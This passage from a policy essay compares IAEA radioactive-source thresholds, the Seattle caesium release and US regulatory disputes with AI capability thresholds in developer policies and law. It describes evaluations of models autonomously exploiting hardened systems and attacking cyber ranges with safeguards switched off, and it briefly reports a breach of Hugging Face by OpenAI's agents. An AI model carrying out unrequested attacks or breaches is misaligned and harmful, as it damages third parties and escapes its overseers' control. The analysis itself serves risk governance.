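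This gives people a reason to stay just under the threshold. A manufacturer might make a weaker source, which would reduce the danger, but a thief might buy several. GAO's investigators deliberately applied for a source slightly below the Category 2 threshold. Lowering the threshold to a ratio of 1 would create the same incentive there and would mean regulating many more owners.

Regulators can instead reduce the difference in controls between sources just above and just below a threshold. The NRC staff's 2022 draft would have required anyone selling a Category 3 source to check the buyer's licence online or with the regulator, but it would not have required the buyer to fingerprint anyone.

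## Cancer, contamination and economic loss outside the D-value

The IAEA based its D-values only on severe injuries from high doses, but material that escapes can also give small doses to many people. Even if nobody falls ill at the time, some may develop cancer later, and the authorities may have to close a building for years or clear part of a city. GAO and the NRC disagree about Category 3 largely because GAO wants economic losses to count, so it matters whether the IAEA had good reasons for leaving them out.

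### The IAEA's reasons

In 2003 the IAEA excluded the socioeconomic consequences of accidents and attacks because the method for measuring and comparing them, especially between countries, was "not yet fully developed". In its 2005 Safety Guide, the IAEA wrote that no such method existed yet. Both reasons are practical, and neither implies that economic losses are unimportant.

The IAEA did not list public fear as a separate exclusion. GAO counts public panic as a socioeconomic consequence, along with decontamination costs and lost access to property. Fear can be expensive even when few people are contaminated. At Goiânia, the authorities monitored about 450 people for every one they found contaminated.

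The IAEA gave a different reason for leaving out cancer. In 2003 it argued that acute injuries would probably overshadow any extra cancer risk in the short term. In 2005 it added that sources in higher categories generally carry a higher cancer risk too, so the ranking partly reflects cancer even though the D-value does not include it.

This reasoning works well for one person near an intact source, since a stronger source gives a higher dose and therefore a higher risk of both acute injury and cancer. It works less well when material disperses. If the risk of cancer rises in proportion to dose, the expected number of cancers is the same among 1,000 people who each receive 0.01 Gy as among ten people who each receive 1 Gy. All ten reach the IAEA's whole-body criterion, but none of the 1,000 comes near it, and they have no acute injuries to outweigh the cancers.

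The IAEA also left out doses that doctors intentionally give patients, deliberate swallowing of radioactive material, and injuries before birth.

The Safety Guide does take some account of contamination. It describes for the public what might happen if a fire or explosion dispersed a source, including, for the top three categories, the area people would have to clean up.

| Category | Permanent or life-threatening injury to people nearby | Area to clean up |
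|---|---|---|
| 1 | Possible but unlikely | A square kilometre or more for large sources |
| 2 | Possible but very unlikely | Probably no more than a square kilometre |
| 3 | Possible but extremely unlikely | Probably no more than a small fraction of a square kilometre |
| 4 | No permanent injury | Not mentioned |
| 5 | No permanent injury | Not mentioned |

The category does not depend on the clean-up areas. An accident in Seattle in 2019 showed that a Category 4 amount can require clean-up, although a reader could conclude from the table that it would not.

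### The Seattle release

On 2 May 2019 a contractor was removing a caesium-137 source from an irradiator at a University of Washington research building in Seattle. It was working for a programme of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a US agency that helps owners protect or dispose of their sources. Workers accidentally cut into the capsule while trying to take it out of its holder. According to the official investigation, NNSA's *Sealed Source Recovery at the University of Washington* (2020), they did not notice for about 75 minutes, and the building's main ventilation ran for another 30 to 60 minutes.

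The source contained 2,900 curies, or about 107 TBq. Its A/D ratio was therefore about 1,070, which is in Category 1. Only a small part of the caesium escaped. GAO puts the release at about 1.25 curies, or 0.046 TBq, which gives a ratio of

0.046 / 0.1 = 0.46

A source of that activity would be in Category 4, at 0.46 times the D-value. On the IAEA's model, even that ratio overstates the danger, because the D-value of caesium-137 is based on an intact source in someone's pocket. The dangerous amount of dispersed caesium-137 is 20 TBq, more than 400 times what escaped.

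The immediate health effects fit that prediction. Thirteen people were exposed, and the ten who went to the emergency room left hospital the next day, according to the Associated Press' *Radioactive substance spills at UW Medicine building* (2019). The fire department found no life-threatening conditions that night. Some workers and observers had caesium inside their bodies as well as on their skin, which may slightly raise their risk of cancer.

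The economic losses were much larger than the injuries would suggest. Caesium spread through the building via the ventilation and a lift shaft, and reached the roof of the building next door. The university kept the whole building closed until April 2021. GAO reports that the accident affected more than 80 research programmes and displaced over 200 researchers and laboratory staff, some of whom had to look for jobs elsewhere. NNSA estimated the total cost at $156 million, including clean-up and reconstruction.

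That figure is more than twice an estimate made during the work. Slides on the website of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, give the earlier estimate as $66 million to $72 million. The two estimates may not cover exactly the same items, but even people who knew which building was contaminated seem to have had trouble predicting the cost.

The Seattle accident is strong evidence that releasing less than half a D-value of caesium can cause heavy losses. It gives less support for stricter controls on weak sources, because the caesium came from a Category 1 source that was already subject to the strictest rules and had not been stolen. The investigators called the accident a near miss because slightly more damage to the capsule could have released far more caesium.

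### The argument for counting contamination

GAO thinks the NRC's security rules should take losses like these into account. The argument has four steps:

1. Material from a source can cause large losses without severely injuring anyone.
2. Governments use the A/D ratio to decide how well owners must protect sources from theft.
3. That protection should reflect all the serious losses a thief could cause, including economic ones.
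4. The A/D ratio reflects only severe injuries.

If all four are true, governments are giving too little protection to sources whose main danger is contamination.

Hardly anyone disputes that contamination can do great damage without severe injuries. The IAEA calls injuries from a dispersed source unlikely, even for Category 1. The US Department of Homeland Security told GAO that a dirty bomb with material from any of the top three categories would probably cause no direct radiation casualties, but could cause severe economic damage. In a 2021 report cited by GAO, the National Academies found that releases too small to cause deterministic effects could have serious and lasting economic and social consequences. They concluded that a safety system based only on deterministic effects "may provide an inadequate level of protection to society".

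Governments use the categories for security, and in 2003 the IAEA listed protection against malicious use among their purposes. But it also warned that the categories might not suit tasks in which other factors dominate, such as the disposal of old sources. If contamination is the main danger from a dirty bomb, protection against dirty bombs may be another such task by the IAEA's reasoning.

The main disagreement is over whether security rules should take economic losses into account. NNSA and the Department of Homeland Security consider these losses when they set priorities for their security programmes, but the NRC does not consider them when it writes its rules. It said in 2014 that doing so would be "a significant change" in its basic assumptions. Yet in 2010 it and other agencies had endorsed a definition of a "significant" dirty bomb that included socioeconomic damage. The NRC seems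 to accept that the losses would be serious, but not that they should determine its security rules.

Deaths during an evacuation are harder for the NRC to set aside, because a policy of counting only health effects doesn't obviously exclude them. Experts consulted for GAO's *Combating Nuclear Terrorism* (2019) wanted regulators to consider these deaths, along with clean-up costs. The NRC summarises GAO as assuming a large dirty bomb that causes up to $30 billion in damage and clean-up costs and about 1,500 deaths from the evacuation. One could reply that the decision to evacuate, rather than the radiation, would cause these deaths, and that better emergency planning could prevent some.

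The NRC said in 2019 that GAO had relied on unlikely scenarios and selected expert opinions, Euronews (2019) reported. This is a reasonable concern, because a loss of $30 billion is a poor guide to policy unless we know how likely it is. According to HSToday, the NRC also complained that GAO had looked only at consequences and ignored the threat of an attack and the vulnerability of sources. But the D-value, on which the NRC's thresholds are based, also ignores threat and vulnerability. By 2024, GAO found that the NRC, NNSA and the Department of Homeland Security broadly agreed about threat and vulnerability, and differed mainly about which consequences should count.

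### Turning a loss into an activity

Even if the NRC agreed to count economic losses, it would need a way to calculate a source's activity from a loss, as the IAEA does from a dose. The IAEA's doubts about a method are most convincing here.

According to GAO, Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, estimated in 2017 and 2018 that a dirty bomb containing a Category 1 or Category 3 quantity of radioactive material could cause $24 billion to $30 billion in damage and economic losses. For any one radionuclide, a Category 1 quantity is more than 100 times as large as a Category 3 quantity. If the scenarios are comparable, the loss therefore hardly depends on the activity.

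This would make a threshold very unstable. Suppose, for illustration, that a Category 3 quantity causes a loss of $24 billion, that 100 times the activity causes a loss of $30 billion, and that the loss L varies as a power of the activity A:

L ∝ A^b, with b = ln(30/24) / ln(100) ≈ 0.05

To find the activity that causes a given loss, a regulator would invert the relationship:

A ∝ L^(1/b) ≈ L^21

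Raising the acceptable loss by 10% would then raise the threshold about sevenfold.

The D-value depends little on the risk chosen as acceptable, because the chance of an acute injury rises steeply with dose. In the IAEA's marrow model, doubling the accepted risk of death from 5% to 10% raises the dose for a brief exposure by only 13%, from about 2.9 Gy to 3.3 Gy. A threshold based on acceptable loss could shift much more, even if people disagreed only slightly about how much loss to accept.

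Losses cannot vary this little with activity across the whole range, since the Seattle accident cost less than a hundredth of Sandia's lower figure. That accident happened inside one building, so the difference also reflects where the material went. The IAEA notes that the area to clean up depends on the radionuclide, its activity, the weather and how the material disperses. Strict clean-up limits, like those at Goiânia, can also enlarge that area and make the same release more expensive.

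The IAEA's descriptions imply that the clean-up area shrinks considerably from Category 1 to Category 3, while Sandia's estimates imply that the economic loss does not. Both could be right if most of the loss comes from closing a busy district, regardless of its exact size. Anyone can recalculate a D-value from the IAEA's tables, but outsiders cannot check all of Sandia's work because its 2019 study of a Category 2 quantity is not public.

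The D-value also depends on invented scenarios, and a regulator could similarly define a standard city district to estimate economic losses. However, bone marrow responds to radiation much the same in every country, while property prices and clean-up rules differ. This is a good reason to keep economic losses out of an international scale, but a weaker one for the NRC, which regulates one country and could use estimates that other US agencies already rely on.

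### What stricter controls would cost

In 2017 the NRC's staff estimated the cost of tightening controls on Category 3 sources by adding them and their licences to its national databases. GAO reports that the most expensive option would cost the NRC, the states and industry a total of about $11 million to set up and $1.7 million a year to run, at 2023 prices. The staff concluded that the risk did not justify the expense.

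That conclusion depends heavily on which losses count. If we spread the set-up cost over ten years, tracking costs about $2.8 million a year. It would pay for itself by preventing one loss of $24 billion every 8,600 years, or one loss the size of Seattle's every 56 years. If only acute radiation injuries count, and a dirty bomb would cause hardly any, tracking has almost no benefit, even if an attack is likely.

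This calculation doesn't prove that tracking is worthwhile. Nobody knows how many attacks a database would prevent, and it would have made no difference in Seattle. The estimate also leaves out the cost of fingerprinting, alarms and other measures that would be required if the full Category 2 rules applied. A hospital or drilling company could have to pay for these measures even if its sources are unlikely to be stolen.

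### Other possible thresholds

Padilla and colleagues at Sandia suggest a smaller change. They think D-values work well for safety but may work less well for security, because the physical and chemical form of the material affects how it disperses. They also suggest that the room scenario may describe harm from an adversary better than the pocket scenario does. The pocket scenario currently sets the D1-value for 266 radionuclides, and the room scenario sets it for only five.

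They calculate the effect only for caesium-137, but the dose factors in their report give the results for other radionuclides.

| Radionuclide | Dangerous amount, pocket scenario (TBq) | Dangerous amount, room scenario (TBq) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt-60 | 0.029 | 0.068 | 2.3 times |
| Caesium-137 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 2.5 times |
| Selenium-75 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 2.6 times |
| Gadolinium-153 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 3.3 times |

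The order of the four stays the same, but every threshold rises by a factor of two or three. The change would loosen the controls on these sources, which is the opposite of what GAO wants. The ratio for the Seattle release would fall from 0.46 to 0.16. The room scenario concerns people near an intact source, so it cannot account for contamination.

A threshold based on contamination would need a different calculation. In its simplest form, the threshold activity would be

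A = C × S / f

where C is the activity per square metre at which the authorities close an area, S is the largest area they are prepared to see closed, and f is the fraction of the source that spreads over it. A country that halved its clean-up limit C would also halve its threshold. The fraction f can vary enormously, and in Seattle it was only about 0.04%. It also depends on the form of the material, so two sources with the same radionuclide and activity could need different thresholds. The area S is a political choice, though so was the IAEA's decision about which injuries to count.

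A contamination threshold based on how long an area might stay closed would also rank caesium-137 well above iridium-192, although their D-values are almost the same. Iridium contamination would nearly disappear within two years, while caesium contamination would last for decades.

NNSA already gives caesium priority in one programme, which helps hospitals and universities pay to replace caesium irradiators with machines that contain no radioactive material. The programme replaces cobalt irradiators only occasionally, according to GAO. Yet cobalt-60 is more than three times as dangerous as the same activity of caesium-137 by D-value. The availability of suitable machines may explain part of the difference, but NNSA also uses estimates of economic damage to decide where to promote alternatives. In 2018 Congress set a goal of eliminating caesium blood irradiators from the United States by 2027,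 which would remove their contamination risk without requiring agreement on a new threshold.

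## How AI capability thresholds are set today

GAO and the NRC can say exactly what they disagree about because the IAEA published which injuries it counted and how it converted them into activities. AI developers and lawmakers have also published thresholds since 2023, and we can ask the same four questions about each one. Did the developer or lawmakers state a harm? Did they state a scenario in which it happens? Does a calculation link the property they measure to the harm? Has anyone checked the threshold against real events?

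### Ability, risk and training compute

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or law requires extra safeguards. One example is the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. Testers check for such abilities by giving the system tasks and judging the results.

A risk threshold is a limit on the expected harm, or the probability of a given harm, that a developer must not exceed. In aircraft design, for example, a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. To apply a risk threshold to AI, a developer would have to estimate what a system can do, how many people would misuse it, and how much damage they would do.

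A training-compute threshold is a set number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can calculate a model's total before training starts, so the threshold is easy to apply, but it does not measure ability. Two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in what they can do, just as two radionuclides with the same activity can differ in how dangerous they are.

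### Compute lines and harm figures in law

The European Union's AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those with "high-impact capabilities" that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, regulators presume that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold or change the threshold.

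The threshold of 10²⁵ operations therefore picks out models near the frontier of ability, regardless of how much harm they could do. That is reasonable for a rule that decides which developers must assess their models' risks. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so the most capable model just under the threshold can do more each year.

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. It covers four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For each risk, developers normally define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They may add estimates of risk to these tiers. Under the code, they also separately estimate how probable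 and how severe each harm is, but they can do so in words.

California's lawmakers put figures on the harm. Their Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

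- give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon
- carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

California's SB 53 requires frontier AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines the harm but leaves developers to decide which capabilities could lead to it. It does not require them to calculate thresholds as the IAEA does.

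### What developers count as dangerous

Twelve AI companies had published safety policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In 2024, METR found that every policy it compared used capability thresholds.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Unlike the IAEA, OpenAI counts economic losses. The framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat and also needs safeguards during development.

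In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. This is a form of uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a task when they use an AI system. OpenAI does not say how much assistance is "meaningful", so raising a novice's chance of success from 1% to either 2% or 50% could qualify. A model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI says this could lead to millions of deaths.

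Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two similar thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, usually known as CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The summary *CB Threat Models* lists one Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, as probably having reached this threshold.

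To reach CB-2, a model must be able to replace expertise that only a few hundred specialists have, so that a well-funded team could develop and use a new weapon without recruiting one of them. Anthropic says the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The weapon must be able to cause consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. That is a real event to compare with, but it doesn't give a precise figure, since governments reported about seven million deaths and estimates of the true toll are at least twice as high.

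Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold in May 2026. The old wording described a model that could assist "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but a model that greatly speeds up such a team without replacing a leading specialist could plausibly meet only the old wording.

Google DeepMind's method is the closest of the three to the IAEA's. According to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines a critical capability level as "the minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to cause that harm. The IAEA also worked back from paths to injury, but it could calculate the smallest activity that would cause an injury. Google DeepMind does not describe an equivalent calculation,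 and it acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. They serve much the same purpose as the IAEA's reference levels, which lie just below the threshold for an injury. If a model reaches an alert threshold but the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level, the company may move the alert threshold.

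Some of the most precise numbers in these policies measure the speed of AI research rather than injuries or losses. OpenAI considers self-improvement Critical if, for several months, a model produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. Anthropic looks at whether automated research has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. Both thresholds are easier to check than "meaningful" assistance, but neither company calculates how much harm would result from research at that speed.

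### The answers compared

| Threshold | Harm stated? | Scenario stated? | Calculation from measured property to harm? | Checked against events? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA's D-value | Yes, with doses | Yes, with exposure times | Yes | Partly, against 16 accidents |
| OpenAI's High and Critical levels | Yes, with figures | In outline | None given | No |
| Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 | In words, with COVID-19 as a comparison for CB-2 | In outline | None given | No |
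| Google DeepMind's critical capability levels | In words | In outline | None given | No |
| EU presumption at 10²⁵ operations | Only as a broad definition of systemic risk | No | No | No |
| EU code of practice | In words, for four kinds of risk | Developers supply them | Not required | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, with figures | In outline | Not required | No |

The last column lists no accidents because no AI system appears to have caused harm on the scale that OpenAI or Anthropic describes. Incidents such as the July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did far less damage. Without accidents to learn from, the calculation matters more, because it is the only part of the reasoning that outsiders could check.

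OpenAI's documents suggest that its harm figure has little influence on where it sets its thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU code, covers harms that include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from one incident. Yet its top tier for cyberattacks repeats the Critical definition almost word for word, and the tier below closely follows the High definition. The biological tiers match the biological Critical and High definitions in the same way.

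The financial figure in the newer document is more than a hundred times lower, but the capabilities that trigger action have hardly changed. By contrast, if the IAEA halved the dose it considered dangerous, the D1-value would halve too.

OpenAI may use the harm figures only to decide which dangers deserve attention. A model able to break into many well-defended systems could plausibly cause either loss, since the cost of a cyberattack depends heavily on the target. But a weaker model might also cause a loss of $1 billion, and OpenAI's tiers can't be used to work out how much weaker it could be. OpenAI calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", but their definitions contain no test score or probability.

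### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI placed its model GPT-6 Astra above one of these lines because it could not rule out that the model was Critical in cybersecurity. The company announced this finding on 7 August 2026 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It confirmed the finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), where it also called Astra the first model it had placed at that level.

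Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of these things:

- find unknown software flaws and develop working ways to exploit them, at all levels of severity and "in many hardened real-world critical systems", without human intervention
- devise new strategies for attacks on well-defended targets and carry them out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

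OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, in which a model has to exploit known flaws. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI worried that it might have seen test material during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Astra succeeded in running its own code much more often than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and generated far less text. During the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

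Experts then assessed Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra combined previously unknown flaws in the browser into an attack that escaped its protective isolation and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. It also found several flaws in the operating system and combined them to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is good evidence that Astra can do the hardest part of what OpenAI's definition describes. The ExploitBench score alone would have been much weaker evidence, because the definition concerns unknown flaws and the test used known ones. A perfect score also doesn't show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test.

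The evidence is less clear about the rest of the definition. OpenAI does not say which of the two conditions Astra met or how many systems count as "many", and the expert assessments it describes involved one browser and one operating system. It also does not say how much the experts helped, though the definition requires a model to work without human intervention. In its summary, OpenAI makes the slightly looser claim that Astra can work "without a person guiding each step".

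OpenAI's framework allows for this. Scores set in advance indicate that a model may have reached a threshold, but the company makes the final determination by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Another developer with the same results could reasonably have waited for more systems to be tested, whereas an A/D ratio leaves much less room for disagreement.

OpenAI also gave no estimate of the deaths or losses Astra could cause. It measured the model's ability to break into software and relied on its framework for the link to severe harm. The company had written there in 2025 that such an ability "could lead to catastrophe". That claim may well be right, but OpenAI did not check it in the Astra tests.

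The threshold affected OpenAI's decisions. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It had already paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and it held back a larger training run until 28 August. It then decided its safeguards were sufficient for release, with tighter limits on access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

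The safeguards have the same problem as the threshold, because OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have been enough. In its tests of attempts to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

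### Whether to start from an acceptable risk

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that developers should decide how much risk is acceptable before they decide which abilities are dangerous. For example, a developer might require that an AI system not raise the probability of a large loss from cybercrime by more than a stated amount:

P(loss of at least X with the system) − P(loss of at least X without it) ≤ Y

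Here X is a sum of money and Y is a number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use a risk threshold like this to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to choose X and Y.

The D-value has a similar structure, since an inspector can apply it without estimating anyone's dose. The main difference is that the D-value leaves out the probability of losing control of a source, whereas P in the formula would have to include the probability that criminals use the system.

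A published risk threshold would make capability thresholds easier to criticise. If a developer said it would accept an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the probability of a given loss, others could argue that this was too much, or that its capability threshold allowed a larger increase. They could also compare its tolerance for biological risks with its tolerance for cyber risks. When a capability threshold relies on a phrase such as "significantly help", readers cannot tell whether they disagree with the developer about the facts or about how much risk people should bear.

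The argument for basing decisions directly on capabilities is that estimates of AI risk are still poor, which Koessler and colleagues accept. To estimate the risk of misuse, a developer would have to know roughly how many people would try to cause harm, how much the system would improve their chances, and how much damage they would do. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, their product could be wrong by a factor of 1,000. A company eager to release a model could then reach almost any answer by choosing favourable assumptions. Test results can also be disputed, as Astra shows, but a developer can get them before release and an outside tester can repeat the tests.

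Poor risk estimates are a good reason not to decide whether to release a model on calculated risk alone, but a weaker reason to leave the calculation out when setting a capability threshold. The IAEA published its derivation of the D-values even though they were uncertain, so others can now suggest specific changes.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) proposes that a developer first state its risk tolerance and then translate it into pairs of measurable thresholds, one for a sign of danger and one for the safeguards needed in response. For example, if a model reached a certain score on a cyber test, the safeguards would have to reach a certain level of effectiveness to keep the risk within the tolerance. Under this framework, OpenAI would have had to say in advance whether 91.5% was enough.

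Developers have moved towards judging risk, but have not stated how much they would accept. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of its four risk categories. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, in which it assesses the overall risk from its models and whether the benefits justify it, but it says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. These judgements can use more evidence than a single test score, but without a stated limit, outsiders have little basis for holding a company to account.

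Several developers also consider what their competitors do. Google DeepMind considers that releasing a model probably adds little risk if similarly capable models are already available with few safeguards. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and that OpenAI's safeguards stay stricter than the rival's. There is some sense in this, since withholding one model does little to prevent misuse if criminals can use a similar one.

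A risk threshold that limits only the increase in risk could let total risk rise far above what anyone would have accepted at the start. Once one company had released a dangerous model, others could release similar models and each correctly claim to have added little risk. The IAEA avoided this problem because a D-value does not depend on how many other sources exist. A caesium source in someone's pocket is just as dangerous if there are a hundred others in the same city.

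## Deriving an AI threshold from a model of harm

None of the developers' policies contains a calculation that starts with a measured ability and ends with a harm. To see what one would involve, we can apply the IAEA's steps to cyberattacks, which AI systems can now assist or carry out alone:

1. Choose the harm. The IAEA chose death and permanent injury. For a cyberattack, the harm could be a stated financial loss, or an intruder's full control of a company's network.
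2. List the ways it could happen. The IAEA considered a source in a pocket, a source in a room and material that escapes. An AI list might include a criminal who directs a model at a company, a novice who asks it for help, and a model that starts an attack nobody requested.
3. Link a measured property to the harm. The IAEA converted activity into dose and dose into injury. For AI, the link would run from a test result to the chance that an attack succeeds.
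4. Work backwards to find the test result at which each scenario becomes dangerous.
5. Take the lowest answer as the threshold.
6. Compare the threshold with real incidents.

The regulator must also decide whether to include the chance that anyone attempts an attack. The D-value leaves out the corresponding chance of losing control of a source. An AI threshold could likewise leave out the chance of an attempt, or it could weight each harm by its probability.

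### A threshold that assumes control has failed

An AI threshold derived in the same way as the D-value would assume that safeguards have already failed, so that either a criminal has unrestricted use of the model or the model is attacking without instructions. The threshold would be the lowest ability at which an attack on a standard target has, say, a 5% chance of success, the same figure as in the IAEA's injury criterion.

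Each AI scenario would also need a limit on the attacker's time or spending, because a model that runs for longer is more likely to succeed. This limit would be equivalent to exposure time in the IAEA's model, which assumed that someone carries a source for 10 hours.

As with the D-value, good safeguards cannot make the hazard look small and so become an argument for removing them.

Testers can measure success under these conditions directly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, for models to attack. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps that would take people about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

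The Last Ones had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both solved the Zero Energy cybersecurity simulation by December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run with their cyber safeguards switched off, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the results as 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

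If Zero Energy were the standard target, both Astra models' success rates would be far above a 5% threshold. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times in a row, which would have had less than a 5% chance of happening if its true success rate were below 78%.

It is harder to show that a model is below the threshold, because a few failures do not rule out a success rate of 5%. A tester would need 59 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the rate was below 5%. If each run cost $429, the median cost of a successful attack by GPT-6 Astra, the 59 runs would cost about $25,000, which a developer or government could easily afford.

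But Zero Energy represents only part of a harm model. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the range differed from a real company. It had automated protection but no security team, used no cloud services, and had some Windows defences turned off. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

Peter Haigh of the British government's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Either way, someone would still have to estimate how much a company loses when an intruder controls its network.

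A success rate also makes a poor scale above the threshold because it stops at 100%, whereas the A/D ratio runs into the millions. The cost of a successful attack might work better. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 and its predecessor's was about two and a half times as high, although both had perfect scores. Dividing an invented reference cost of $10,000 by each median gives ratios of about 60 and 23. A price cut would raise these ratios without any change in ability, so running time might be a better measure.

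### A threshold that includes the number of attacks

The probability-weighted design starts from the extra loss that a model would cause in a year:

attempts × added probability of success × loss per success = added loss

Setting the added loss equal to the amount society will tolerate gives the threshold:

added probability = tolerated loss / (attempts × loss per success)

The following figures are invented. Suppose criminals use the model for 100 attempts a year, each success costs $50 million, and society tolerates an extra $500 million in losses a year. The threshold is then 500 / (100 × 50) = 0.10, so the model may raise the chance of success by at most ten percentage points. The threshold depends heavily on the number of attempts.

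| Attempts per year | Highest tolerable added probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 |

With 10 attempts, a model would have to turn certain failure into certain success just to reach the limit, and with fewer attempts no model could reach it. With 1,000 attempts, a model that raised the chance of success by two percentage points would be well over the limit.

The threshold therefore varies by a factor of 100 across these estimates. The IAEA's Categories 2 and 4 each span a factor of 100, and Category 3 spans a factor of 10, so an error of that size in a D-value could move a source by one or two categories. D-values are also uncertain by a factor of ten or more, but here the factor of 100 comes from a single input. If the loss per success were equally uncertain, the highest and lowest thresholds could differ by a factor of 10,000.

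The formula also treats the number of attempts as fixed, although a cheap and capable model may encourage more of them. Suppose that without the model criminals make 100 attempts a year and 5% succeed, at a cost of $250 million. If the model triples the attempts and leaves the success rate at 5%, the cost rises to $750 million. This uses up the whole $500 million allowance, yet the added probability of success is zero. A complete calculation would compare the totals:

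N₁p₁L₁ − N₀p₀L₀ ≤ T

Here N is the number of attempts, p the probability of success, L the loss per success and T the tolerated loss. Subscript 1 marks values with the AI model and subscript 0 marks values without it.

### From probability to a test score

A regulator would still have to convert the added probability into something a tester can measure. Suppose an attack has n steps, all of which must succeed, and the model completes each one independently with probability q. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is

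P = qⁿ

For a ten-step attack that would fail without the model, P reaches 0.01 when q is 0.63 and 0.10 when q is 0.79. A tenfold disagreement about the number of attempts therefore changes q, the required reliability per step, by only about a quarter. The D-value similarly changes little with the exact risk of injury chosen.

Because P rises steeply with q, small improvements in q also matter. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version. Under the formula, its reliability per step would have risen only from 96.3% to 98.4%. A tester who got reliability wrong by two percentage points could therefore misjudge the chance of success by a factor of two.

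The formula is crude because steps differ in difficulty and a model can often retry a failed step. It predicts that the earlier version would complete about 18 steps on average before failing, but AISI observed 22. A regulator would need to fit a curve to results from many models and ranges.

### What the published risk models add

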